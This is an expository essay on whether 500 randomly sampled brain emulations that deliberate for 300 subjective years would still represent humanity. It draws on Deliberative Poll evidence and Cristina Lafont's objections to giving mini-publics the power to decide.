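# Whether a representative sample stays representative after centuries of deliberation

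## The proposal and the terms it uses

A group can represent a population's views when it is chosen but not later, because its members have read, listened and argued while everyone else has carried on as before. Political theorists dispute what this implies for citizens' assemblies and similar bodies, whose members meet for a weekend or over some months. The same question arises in a much stronger form for a speculative proposal about humanity's long-term future. Technicians would make computer copies of a representative group of people, the copies would think for centuries about what is worth wanting, and the living would treat their conclusions as guidance or even as a decision.

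Suppose that an international body draws 500 people by lottery from the world's adult population. Technicians make one software copy of each person's brain, leaving the person unharmed. The 500 copies live together in a simulated environment for 300 subjective years, with libraries, teachers and no other work to do. At the end, the body asks them what humanity should value, and their answers differ from the ones they gave at the start. The question is whether the copies still represent anyone but themselves.

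### Samples and mini-publics

A representative sample is a group whose views and traits are distributed as they are in the population, within sampling error (the chance variation from picking some people and not others). A lottery that gives everybody the same chance of selection tends to produce such a group, and larger groups tend to match the population more closely. If 60 percent of the world's adults hold some view, a random sample of 500 will contain about 300 people who hold it, and 19 samples out of 20 will contain between 279 and 321. The usual margin of error on an evenly divided question is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 4.4 percentage points.

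A random sample represents small minorities less reliably. If one adult in a thousand holds a view, which would mean several million people worldwide, the chance that a random 500 includes none of them is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent. Missing them hardly affects the totals in an opinion poll, but in a group that will argue for 300 years, it leaves nobody to make the case for their view.

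The definition is also specific to a time. A sample that represents a population at one time can stop representing it if either the sample or the population changes.

A mini-public is a group of citizens, picked by lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it and give a judgment on it. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are mini-publics. Organisers often adjust the lottery so that the group matches the population in gender, age, region and level of schooling.

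The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll, a form of mini-public. Organisers survey a random sample on an issue. The participants then receive briefing material that sets out the competing positions, discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they privately fill in the same questionnaire. They need not reach a common verdict, unlike members of a citizens' assembly that votes on recommendations. The result is two measurements of the same people's opinions, one before deliberation and one after.

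The case of the 500 is close to a Deliberative Poll, but the deliberation lasts 300 years, nearly 55,000 times as long as the usual two-day weekend. Unlike in a weekend poll, each participant has an exact counterpart outside who did not deliberate, the person whose brain the technicians copied. Asking both the same questions would show how far the participant's views have changed.

### Emulations and their originals

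An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. The living person it comes from is called its original. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, the philosopher and computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the procedure as scanning a biological brain, loading the result into a computer and running it in enough detail to preserve what the brain does. An emulation is software, so its owners could copy it any number of times.

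*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, which separates emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain it models, by whatever means, while an emulation gives those outputs because it reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write in the person's style and repeat their opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

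The distinction matters for the 500 because people who reflect for centuries will reach questions they had never considered when the technicians copied them, and no record of their past opinions would settle how they would answer. A diary model could only extend old patterns of speech to the new question. The deliberators therefore have to be emulations in the strict sense, or their conclusions would be weak evidence about the people they represent.

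The emulations also have to be able to change. Zanichelli and colleagues count full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections between nerve cells, among the minimum requirements for a brain emulation. Without it, an emulation could not form lasting memories, let alone give up a conviction after hearing a good argument. The top grade on their scale for how long a model can keep learning is "years", but a 300-year deliberation would require much longer.

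No human emulation exists today. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, according to the same report. Nobody has yet uploaded even a fly, as Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Present methods of mapping the wiring work only on dead tissue and destroy it, so the case assumes a future technique that leaves the original alive.

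The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), urges scepticism about whether a map of the wiring would be enough, since finer details such as the chemistry of the cells may also shape personality, intelligence and experience. The case sets this doubt aside and assumes that on the first morning each emulation would answer any question just as its original would.

### Subjective time

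Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that it is proportional to the speed of computation: a computer that runs the same computation in half the time produces the same experience, in the same amount. To change the speed, as Oesterheld notes, one need only move the emulation to a faster or slower machine. The relation is a simple product:

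subjective time = clock time × speed-up

At a speed-up of one thousand, a subjective century takes 36.5 days of clock time. One clock day contains a thousand subjective days, or about 2.7 years.

| Speed-up | Clock time for a subjective century | Clock time for 300 subjective years | Subjective time in one clock day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 300 years | 1 day |
| 100 | 1 year | 3 years | 100 days |
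| 1,000 | 36.5 days | 109.5 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 53 minutes | 2.6 hours | 2,740 years |

The case of the 500 will use a thousandfold speedup as an illustration, not a forecast. At that speed, 300 years of deliberation take about three and a half months of clock time. Because the originals live through only those months while their emulations live through three centuries, nearly all of the difference that develops between them comes from changes in the emulations. At ordinary speed, the originals would be long dead by the end and the public would consist of other people, so nobody could tell how much of a mismatch came from the deliberators and how much from the public.

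Speed also isolates the deliberators. If an emulation asks its original a question and the reply takes an hour, the emulation waits a thousand subjective hours, or nearly six weeks. The two cannot converse normally unless someone slows the emulation down.

### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what it should value before it takes irreversible steps. The best-known statement of the idea is in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* reproduces. Ord writes that once humanity has made itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, it will be able to take its time "to reflect upon what we truly desire". The irreversible steps that he and others have in mind are very large ones, such as settling how to use the resources of other star systems. The philosopher William MacAskill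 has also argued that humanity should reflect before taking such steps.

Proponents differ widely on how long the long reflection should last. *What is the "long reflection"?* collects suggestions that range from centuries to tens of thousands of years to perhaps a million. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Aldred quotes in his *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), thinks reflection might continue into the deep future, taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise, rather than being a period with a beginning and an end. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, think the whole idea is bad.

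The proposal uses emulations to shorten the wait. At ordinary speed, a 300-year reflection would require some twelve generations to postpone the great decisions, and the people who began it would not live to finish it. Emulations running a thousand times faster would finish in about four months, and the same minds could carry out the whole inquiry.

Ord envisions humanity as a whole reflecting, with everyone free to join in. The compressed version delegates this reflection to 500 emulations while billions of people wait for the result. Emulating everyone would avoid the delegation but take more than ten million times as much computing. If only a sample is emulated, people can reasonably ask what connects its conclusions to them.

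Several writers have supplied parts of this scheme. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed values for millions of years. Such an institution could use emulation to preserve whole human minds and ask them about choices that nobody had foreseen. One goal they list for it is doing whatever some particular group of people would have wanted. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, treats emulation as a temporary stage that might help people build safe AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions that emulations might take part in a long reflection or supply a "ground-truth" for human values, but sets both possibilities aside to look at nearer risks. Paul Christiano's simulated deliberator,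 a single person with an enormous amount of time to think, is a related idea.

These writers want different things from an emulated mind. Finnveden and colleagues ask how an institution could keep its original values, so they treat change as drift. When a hard decision comes up, the institution would start a fresh copy that has had no chance to drift and tell it only what it needs to know. If a well-informed copy endorses something that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject, the institution would look into the discrepancy. An advocate of the long reflection could see the same change as the purpose of reflecting, since there would be little reason to reflect for 300 years if the only acceptable outcome were the opinion one started with. A copy stored on the first morning is the best available record of what a person thought before deliberating, but it doesn't help establish what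 that person would think afterwards.

### Three questions in the word "represent"

Suppose that on the first morning, 350 of the 500 emulations (70 percent) think humans should keep their present biological form, and the public divides the same way. After 300 subjective years, only 100 of the emulations (20 percent) still think so. Someone who asks whether the 500 still represent humanity may mean any of three things.

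One question is whether the deliberators resemble people as they are. On this issue they plainly do not, since the gap is 50 percentage points and sampling error accounts for about four. They may still resemble the public in other respects, such as the countries and religions they come from, so resemblance has to be judged trait by trait.

Another question is whether the deliberators show what people would think after deliberating. This means comparing the 500 with a hypothetical public in which every adult has gone through the same 300 years of deliberation. If support in that public would also have fallen to about 20 percent, the 500 are excellent evidence of that, even though they no longer resemble the actual public. If long deliberation changes people's minds at all, a group whose views still matched the actual public's could not show what deliberation does.

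A third question is whether the deliberators may decide for everyone else, and answering the other two does not settle it. Resembling people is neither necessary nor sufficient for the right to decide for them. An elected politician may vote on behalf of her constituents even if she is older and richer than nearly all of them, while respondents to an opinion poll have no right to pass a law, however closely they resemble the nation. Accurate prediction does not confer the right either, just as a man who would come to love opera after ten years of lessons has not thereby agreed to buy a season ticket.

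A lottery gives good grounds for saying that the 500 resemble humanity at the start. It takes a further argument to conclude that their later views are the ones humanity would have reached, and another to conclude that humanity should be bound by them. It is easy to overlook the need for these arguments.

All of this assumes that the sample was representative on the day of copying, which is a large assumption. Many people would refuse to have their brains copied, and those who agreed might be unusual in the ways that matter. Commercial pressure would also bias the sample. Oesterheld, summarising Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, describes an economy in which about a thousand people, selected for their ability, supply nearly all the emulations. Copying can also bias a sample that was drawn fairly. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), imagines digital people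 who copy themselves hundreds of times to attack a problem in different ways and keep only the most successful version. That might be a good way to solve problems, but the remaining copies would no longer be a random sample of any population.

The case of the 500 rules all of this out by stipulation. Everyone the lottery picks agrees, the technicians copy each person once and correctly, all the emulations run at the same speed, and nobody weeds any of them out. The case does not rule out the effects of living as software. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that an emulation might start with human motives and lose them in such a strange environment. Over 300 years, there may be no clean way to separate the effects of that environment from the effects of argument. But any mismatch at the end arose after the copying, from what the emulations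 learned, said to one another and lived through.

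## How much deliberation changes opinions, and for how long

A Deliberative Poll surveys a representative group before and after it deliberates, which gives direct evidence of how far the group's views move. Many organisers also survey a control group that never deliberates. Views can change very substantially in a few days. Some of these changes fade within a year, while others have lasted at least three months.

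### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, shortly before the American presidential primaries, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend deliberating at a hotel in Dallas. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them from a nationally representative panel. It also recruited 844 controls, who answered essentially the same questions over the same period but received no briefing and joined no discussions.

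The participants followed the usual format, in groups of about 13 that stayed together all weekend. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15 percent of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans were at the other, with most of each party on the same side as its extreme members. By their count, the parties' average positions moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26, relative to the control group. That count includes one proposal, on rejoining a Pacific trade agreement, where the gap did not narrow significantly but both parties ended up in favour.

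Some of the shifts were large for three days of talk. Before the weekend, 79 percent of Republicans wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States, and afterwards 40 percent did. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and support for the Pacific trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 percent. Among Democrats, support fell from 62 to 21 percent for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn, and from 82 to 59 percent for a 15-dollar minimum wage.

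The parties sometimes moved closer without meeting in the middle. Republican support for the newborn bond also fell, from 15 to 5 percent, and the gap narrowed because Democratic support started higher and fell more. On undocumented immigrants, Democrats became more firmly opposed while Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position.

The controls hardly changed. The difference between participants and controls is clearest on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a party. The participating Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and the participating Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. Among the controls, both ratings moved by less than one point.

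On all 26 proposals, participants who began at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side. Anyone who starts at the end of a scale can only move inward, so some of this movement would happen in any repeated survey. The movement was still significant on every proposal after allowing for this with the controls.

### Ten months later

To find out whether the changes lasted, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a policy score. A score of 0 is the most liberal and 10 the most conservative. They calculated it before the weekend, at the end of the weekend and again in July 2020. These are the participants' averages:

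| Subject | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

On immigration, participants moved 1.17 points to the left over the weekend, and less than a third of that shift remained ten months later. On the economy, they moved about half a point to the right and then almost all the way back. Their shift on health care hardly reversed. The overall score moved little even at its peak, partly because the rightward shift on economic questions offset some of the leftward shift elsewhere.

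A third of the overall change remained in July 2020, but the weekend may not have caused it. The control group's views had also changed over the same ten months, which included an election campaign and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the two groups over the whole period, there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy scores.

Other effects did last. In October 2020, a year after the weekend, 59.5 percent of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, against 44.6 percent of the controls. The participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. By July 2020 they were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This gain had not appeared by the end of the weekend, so they seem to have learned this on their own afterwards. Fishkin and colleagues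 call the whole pattern a civic awakening.

The difference in voting needs careful interpretation because the participants started about a third of a point more liberal than the controls. Fishkin and colleagues therefore used the controls to build a statistical model that predicted a person's vote from their starting views and circumstances. Participants who started just left of centre chose Biden more often than the model predicted. But the researchers estimated that the weekend's change in policy views accounted for only about two percentage points of the 15-point difference in Biden's support. The evidence that deliberation made people more engaged is easier to interpret than the evidence that it changed their votes.

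Some reversion is to be expected, because memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. Fishkin and colleagues do not think this harms the purpose of a Deliberative Poll, which is to find out what the public would think when the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments. The participants' judgment can serve as a recommendation even if their opinions later change.

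This is a reasonable defence of a weekend consultation. A government that asks for advice on refugees gets it on Sunday, and the advice is no worse if the advisers have forgotten some of the arguments by July. But the defence means accepting that considered opinions depend on the setting that produced them. The 500 emulations would never leave that setting or return to an old routine, so the reversion after Dallas gives little reason to expect their views to drift back.

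### Other follow-ups

A later poll in the same series produced more durable changes. In June 2023 a national sample of registered voters met online to discuss elections and political reform, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room* records. The organisers questioned the participants and a control group again about three months later. The follow-up summary, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, gives these figures for the whole sample:

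| Position | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on release | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Keep electing representatives from single-member districts | 46% | 40% | 39% |

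About half of the change on the first two questions lasted, as did all of the change on ballot audits. Each of these changes was still significant after three months compared with the controls.

The two follow-ups differ too much to show that the effects of deliberation last longer online or that opinions about elections are stickier. The second interval was less than a third as long and did not extend into a presidential campaign. The two reports also selected their questions differently. The 2024 paper tracked the 26 proposals that divided the parties most, which are probably the ones on which partisan news and friends influence people most. The Stanford summary lists only the changes in policy opinions that lasted, so readers can't tell from it what proportion of all the changes did.

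The series' 2021 climate poll had 962 participants and 661 controls. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, the participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. A year later, participants who considered climate change important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while the controls showed hardly any such link. The two groups did not differ on crime, which nobody had discussed. As in Dallas, the deliberation seems to have had a lasting effect on how people connected their concerns to their votes.

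### How much people change without deliberating

People also change their answers when nothing in particular has happened to them. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two large online Deliberative Polls run with Meta. The first, in 2022, covered 32 countries and had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls.

They used a statistic called Kendall's tau, which compares people two at a time. If Ana favours a proposal more than Ben does before the poll, the question is whether she still favours it more than he does afterwards. Tau is then

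τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means everyone kept their place in the ranking, even if the whole group moved left or right, while a tau of 0 means the old ranking doesn't help predict the new one.

On the typical question in the 2022 poll, tau was very low for both the participants (0.248) and the controls (0.296). About 62 percent of pairs kept their order among the participants, compared with about 65 percent among the controls. Tau was lower for the participants on 69 of the 71 questions, so deliberation had a consistent effect, but the order changed almost as much among the controls, who had only answered the same survey twice.

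Averages over hundreds of people are much steadier than individual answers, which is why the Dallas controls could appear to change so little. If one of the 500 emulations disagrees with its original on a question after 300 subjective years, part of the disagreement may just be the inconsistency the original would show if asked twice. The organisers would have to question the originals more than once to find out how much.

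### Information and discussion

A Deliberative Poll gives people reading material, expert answers and conversation with strangers, any of which might change their minds. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), tried to separate their effects with an experiment inside a poll in New Haven, Connecticut. The 133 participants discussed whether to expand a local airport and whether towns should share the property tax from new commercial development. Half discussed the airport first and the other half started with tax sharing, and all of them answered questions after the first session.

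At that point everyone had accepted the invitation, received briefing papers on both issues and had the chance to chat with other participants, but each half had formally discussed only one issue. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that those who had discussed tax sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it had not changed theirs at all. The formal sessions must therefore have caused most of the change.

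The effect was smaller on the airport question than on tax sharing. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles on the airport in the preceding year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times, so people had already heard most of what there was to say about the airport. Individual knowledge seems to matter in a similar way. Marina Lindell notes studies in which less knowledgeable participants changed their opinions more.

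Every formal session in the New Haven experiment included both conversation and experts, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. It does count against the idea that reading alone is enough. Sandefur and colleagues later ran another experiment that tested the parts of a Deliberative Poll separately. Fishkin and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that information alone changes people's opinions little or not at all.

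The statements made in a group also predict how its members' opinions shift. Goyal and colleagues had language models code 6,232 statements from 116 small groups in a 2021 poll of participants from American colleges. The models rated each statement from 0 (opposed to the proposal) to 2 (in favour). When a group's average statement was one point more favourable, its average opinion shifted about 1.6 points further in favour on a ten-point scale. For participants who had said nothing about the proposal, the corresponding shift was about 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups whose members supported their positions with examples or anecdotes, but not in groups that raised more new ideas.

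This is only a correlation. If the briefing papers had persuaded a group's members before the discussion began, they would both speak in favour and report more favourable opinions afterwards. Still, the result suggests that who a person happens to deliberate with makes some difference to their final opinion.

### Group polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a group that leans one way before a discussion tends to lean further that way after it, which he calls the "law of group polarization". Suppose that nine of twelve people mildly favour a wealth tax. Most of the arguments will be in favour, so each member hears new reasons to support the tax and few to oppose it. A member who wants the group's approval also has a reason to become keener if she finds that the others are keener than she expected.

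Both processes can occur even if the group's original leaning was wrong. If they cause most of the opinion change in deliberation, the change reflects the make-up of the group more than the merits of the question.

Fishkin and colleagues designed their polls to weaken both processes. The briefing papers and expert panels supply arguments that a one-sided group would leave out, and moderators try to make sure the group discusses them. Participants answer the final questionnaire privately, so they don't have to declare a verdict in front of the group.

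The results are hard to judge partly because "polarisation" can mean that two parties move apart or that a single group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. On immigration, Republicans and Democrats in the Dallas sample moved closer together, but the whole sample's average score went from 4.34 to 3.17, further from the midpoint of 5. On the economy, the average moved towards the midpoint. A shift towards one end could come from social pressure or from good arguments that happened to favour that side, and a single case cannot show which.

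A pooled analysis of 21 Deliberative Polls offers a better test. It covers 372 small groups with 5,736 participants in Europe, the United States, China and Australia, and treats each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, which gives 2,601 cases. It measures three kinds of change on a scale from 0 to 1. If *m* is a group's average opinion, *s* is the standard deviation (how widely its members' opinions spread) and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for before and after, then:

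- Homogenisation is *s*₁ − *s*₂. It is positive if the members become more alike.
- Polarisation is *m*₂ − *m*₁ if the group began above 0.5, and *m*₁ − *m*₂ if it began below. It is positive if the average moves towards the nearer end.
- Domination is the movement of the average towards the starting view of the group's socially advantaged members, meaning the men, the better educated or the better paid. It is positive if the group moves their way.

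Groups became more alike in 59.5 percent of cases, but the standard deviation of opinions fell by only 0.013 on average. They polarised in 45.4 percent of cases, slightly less often than they moderated, and moved towards the views of the advantaged in 45 to 49 percent, depending on the kind of advantage. If social pressure were the main force at work, all three of these shifts should usually occur. The average participant's opinion still moved by about 0.2 in one direction or the other, a fifth of the scale.

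These results make it hard to explain opinion change in Deliberative Polls as mainly conformity or deference, but they do not rule out other sources of error. Biased briefing papers on an issue, for example, would push every group the same way. Groups that started on one side of the midpoint would appear to polarise and groups on the other side would appear to moderate, so average polarisation could still be near zero.

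Goyal and colleagues also found no single tendency. In the 2022 poll with Meta, disagreement among participants grew on 28 of the 71 questions and shrank on 43. Among the controls it grew on only two, by less than one percent. They also cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation, about half of which reported an increase in polarisation and half a decrease. Much seems to depend on who takes part and how the organisers run the discussion, and Sunstein's two processes remain a danger wherever nobody guards against them. The 500 would have to guard against them themselves for centuries.

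### Days on policy, not years on values

All of these experiments measured opinions about policies, such as refugee numbers, tax rates and voting rules. The deliberation lasted a few days at most, and the final survey came little more than a year later. The closest the published follow-ups come to measuring a basic value is a question from the 2023 poll about "making sure everyone who wants to vote can do so". Support for that goal was already 75 percent before deliberation, rose to 92 percent afterward, and fell to 85 percent by the follow-up, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. None of the participants spent years considering whether to give up a religion, or how much the interests of animals or future people should count.

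The follow-ups also tracked people who had stopped deliberating, whereas the 500 would continue for 300 years. The weekend figures cannot simply be projected over that period, because if the Dallas sample had kept moving on immigration at 1.17 points a weekend, its average would have reached the end of the scale during the fourth weekend.

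## The objection that changed participants no longer mirror the public

The best-known objection to giving mini-publics power starts from the fact that deliberation changes people's minds. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to giving mini-publics "decisional status", though not to holding them. If a mini-public had this status, officials would carry out its conclusions without asking voters to ratify them. The 500 emulations would have it if the living treated their answer as a decision.

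Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, separates two claims that supporters of mini-publics make. The mirror claim is that a mini-public's views stand for the public's because its members are like the public. The filter claim is that deliberation improves participants' views. Most political arrangements offer only one of these advantages. An expert panel, for example, filters opinion without mirroring the public, and a mass vote does the reverse. Mini-publics seem to offer both, but Lafont argues that supporters cannot rely on both claims to justify letting a mini-public decide.

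### The argument from changed views

Her main argument has five steps:

1. Before deliberation, the views of a well-drawn sample match the population's.
2. Deliberation changes the sample's views and leaves the population's much as they were.
3. After deliberation, therefore, the sample's views no longer match the population's.
4. A group that claims authority because it resembles the people must resemble them when it decides, not only when the lottery picks it.
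5. A mini-public therefore cannot base a right to decide on its resemblance to the people.

Lafont grants the first step for the sake of argument, as in the case of the 500. Supporters can hardly deny the second, because if a Deliberative Poll never changed opinions, a government could learn just as much from an ordinary poll. Lafont quotes Fishkin himself, who writes that the experience changes a microcosm but leaves the rest of the population "largely untouched". She also cites the political scholar John Parkinson, who argues that participants who have studied and debated an issue become more like experts on it than like ordinary citizens. If he is right, the sample would still differ somewhat from the public even if its opinions split in the same percentages, because its members would know more and hold their views for different reasons.

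Supporters can most easily dispute the fourth step. People can resemble one another in several ways, some of which survive deliberation. A nurse who spends a weekend discussing pensions goes home with the same job, income and pension. Lafont accepts a modest version of the mirror claim, in which others can trust participants to try to work out what is best because they are ordinary citizens, less likely than politicians or lobbyists to have hidden agendas. She rejects the stronger version, in which participants share everyone's interests, values and policy aims and so reach the conclusions everyone else would have. Only the stronger version would let a citizen who took no part treat the verdict as her own.

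Even the modest version would be doubtful after 300 years of living as software. The emulations would have interests that the living do not share on questions such as whether humans should keep their biological form, or how much computing power to reserve for digital minds.

Lafont also thinks that a changed sample can mislead people in a way that other bodies cannot. Because a mini-public, unlike a panel of judges, began as a cross-section of the country, it is harder to notice when it has stopped agreeing with the people it speaks for. An announcement that "a representative sample of humanity" had reached a conclusion could mislead people in the same way if the sample had last been representative 300 subjective years earlier.

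A supporter could give up the claim that mini-publics mirror the public and defend them only as a way of getting better decisions. Lafont replies that there would then be no reason to choose the members by lottery from the citizens. Organisers could add well-informed foreigners, exclude biased people, as courts do when selecting juries, or appoint experts. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a random cross-section of the public always gave the best results. The defence is also hard to limit to a few issues. If considered opinions should replace uninformed ones on sentencing or pensions, it is unclear why uninformed voters should still choose the government.

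A mini-public could still be a compromise that does tolerably well at both filtering opinion and mirroring the public, even if experts may filter better and referendums may mirror better. Lafont would answer that deliberation makes the claim to mirror the public false by the time participants decide, so there is no longer any mirroring to weigh against the filtering. This answer is convincing when deliberation turns a majority into a minority, but less so when support rises from 58 to 63 percent, because most of the public already agreed with the winning side.

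### The argument from disagreement

Lafont has another argument, which would apply even if no participant changed their mind. A good sample of a divided public is also divided. If 60 percent of the sample favour a proposal and 40 percent oppose it, the majority does not share the view of the 40 percent of citizens who also oppose it. Those citizens cannot trust the verdict on the ground that the people who reached it are like them.

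Lafont compares mini-publics with organisations that people already trust. Someone who follows the charity Oxfam's advice on poverty relief can't also follow the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. A mini-public contains people who think like each of these organisations, and citizens don't know in advance which side will win. They also can't assume that the majority won because it was better informed, since the minority heard the same evidence and took part in the same discussions. They could read the arguments and decide whether they agree, but then, as Lafont points out, they are trusting themselves and not the mini-public.

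After deliberation, the majority of the sample may no longer resemble the majority of the people, so a supporter might be wrong to say that the two are at least alike.

Longer deliberation affects the two arguments differently. Suppose again that 70 percent of the public want humans to keep their biological form, and that the emulations start out split the same way. The table shows three ways their deliberation might end.

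| Emulations still in favour after 300 years | Gap from the public | Dissenting minority among the emulations |
|---|---|---|
| 350 of 500 | None | 30% |
| 100 of 500 | 50 points | 20% |
| None of 500 | 70 points | None |

The argument from changed views grows stronger as the emulations' views move away from the public's, and 300 years gives them far more time to move than a weekend does. The strength of the argument from disagreement depends on how divided the emulations are at the end. If they all came to agree, that argument would disappear, just when the argument from changed views was strongest. If they split into five camps of 100, the other 400 emulations would disagree with any one camp's verdict, and both arguments could be strong at once. Time alone therefore strengthens only the argument from changed views, and only while opinions keep moving away from where they began.

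### Blind deference

Both arguments support a wider complaint, which Lafont developed in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. A citizen who must accept a mini-public's decision is deferring to it blindly. Several critics took "blindly" to mean "without thinking" or "without information", so Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguished three senses:

- Politically blind deference means having no reason to expect that the other party will decide as one would have decided oneself after thinking about the issue with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way.
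- Reflectively blind deference means having no reason of any kind for deferring to that party.
- Informationally blind deference means knowing nothing about the issue.

Lafont objects only to political blindness. Someone who knows nothing about banking law but votes for a party that shares her values is blind only in the informational sense. Someone who obeys a council of sages because they are probably right has a reason for deferring, so he is not reflectively blind, but he is still politically blind if their decisions may go against everything he values. Political blindness is the extreme case and does not come in degrees. Any reason to expect agreement, even a weak or mistaken one, is enough to avoid it.

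The test refers to what a person would decide on reflection. If the 500 became unanimous after 300 years, the public would have some reason to expect that anyone who went through the same process would agree. Deferring to the 500 might then not be politically blind, even if no living person agreed with their conclusion. But this depends on how much reflection the test allows. Lafont seems to have in mind a citizen who reads up on an issue and thinks it through, not one who spends three centuries on it.

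### The replies and her answers

Fishkin replies that a Deliberative Poll shows what the public would think under good conditions, and that a government has to base its decisions on something. His example is a 2011 poll in Japan, held when the government was considering private pension accounts. Support fell from 69 percent before deliberation to 29 percent afterward, once participants had considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. Fishkin asks which of the two majorities a democratic government should have followed. He adds that people who defer to the majority formed after deliberation need not do so blindly, because they can find out why the participants changed their minds.

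Lafont agrees that a well-run Deliberative Poll reflects the considered judgment of the majority of the population. But she thinks the actual people should rule, rather than the people as they would be if they had deliberated, because "democracies are stuck with the people they have". In her view, a political improvement is democratic only if it changes the minds of the citizens who have to live under the law. Her dispute with Fishkin is therefore mainly about who has the authority to decide, and much less about what the poll is evidence of. His reply shows that a government can still learn something from a changed sample. It does not show that the sample may decide, since citizens who learn the reasons may still reject them.

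Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren defend a more limited use of mini-publics, which they call trust-based. Nobody has time to study every issue, so they think a citizen with no opinion on a referendum question could, with warranted trust, vote as a mini-public recommends, much as she might follow a party or a union. Lafont answers that unless the mini-public is unanimous, a citizen has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does.

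That seems too strong. If 65 percent of a representative sample end up in favour of a proposal, a citizen who knows of nothing that sets her apart from other people should think it about 65 percent likely that she would have ended up in favour too. Lafont accepts similar reasoning in a case that the political theorist Robert Goodin put to her. In that case, a citizen decides to abide by majority votes because Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proved that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives a person their way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly, because he expects the results to match his own values as often as possible.

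She could give a better answer, that people usually know something that sets them apart. A devout Catholic who hears that 65 percent of an assembly favour legal abortion will not conclude that she would probably have favoured it herself. The overall percentage gives some people a good reason to defer and others hardly any, so it cannot support a rule that everyone must defer.

Lafont also worries about many people voting on trust in a mini-public. Suppose a proposal would have won 65 percent of the vote, but citizens who know only that a mini-public backed it raise this to 80 percent. The result would exaggerate how many people had been persuaded and discourage those still campaigning against the proposal.

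Goodin argues more broadly that deference is not blind if people use their own judgment to choose whom to follow. He imagines a citizen who thinks that correctness matters most in a public decision and that majority votes are the most likely to be correct. Lafont replies that this citizen is politically blind, though not reflectively blind, because correct decisions may conflict with his values. Goodin suggests that the citizen could adopt each decision as his own simply because it is probably correct, but Lafont answers that this is impossible. Suppose a majority approves editing the genes of human embryos. It might do so because the technique is harmless, because the benefits outweigh the risks, or because it accepts utilitarianism. Each reason has different implications for what else a person should believe. Someone who knows only the decision cannot tell which of his other beliefs he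 has to give up, so he can obey it but cannot adopt it as his own.

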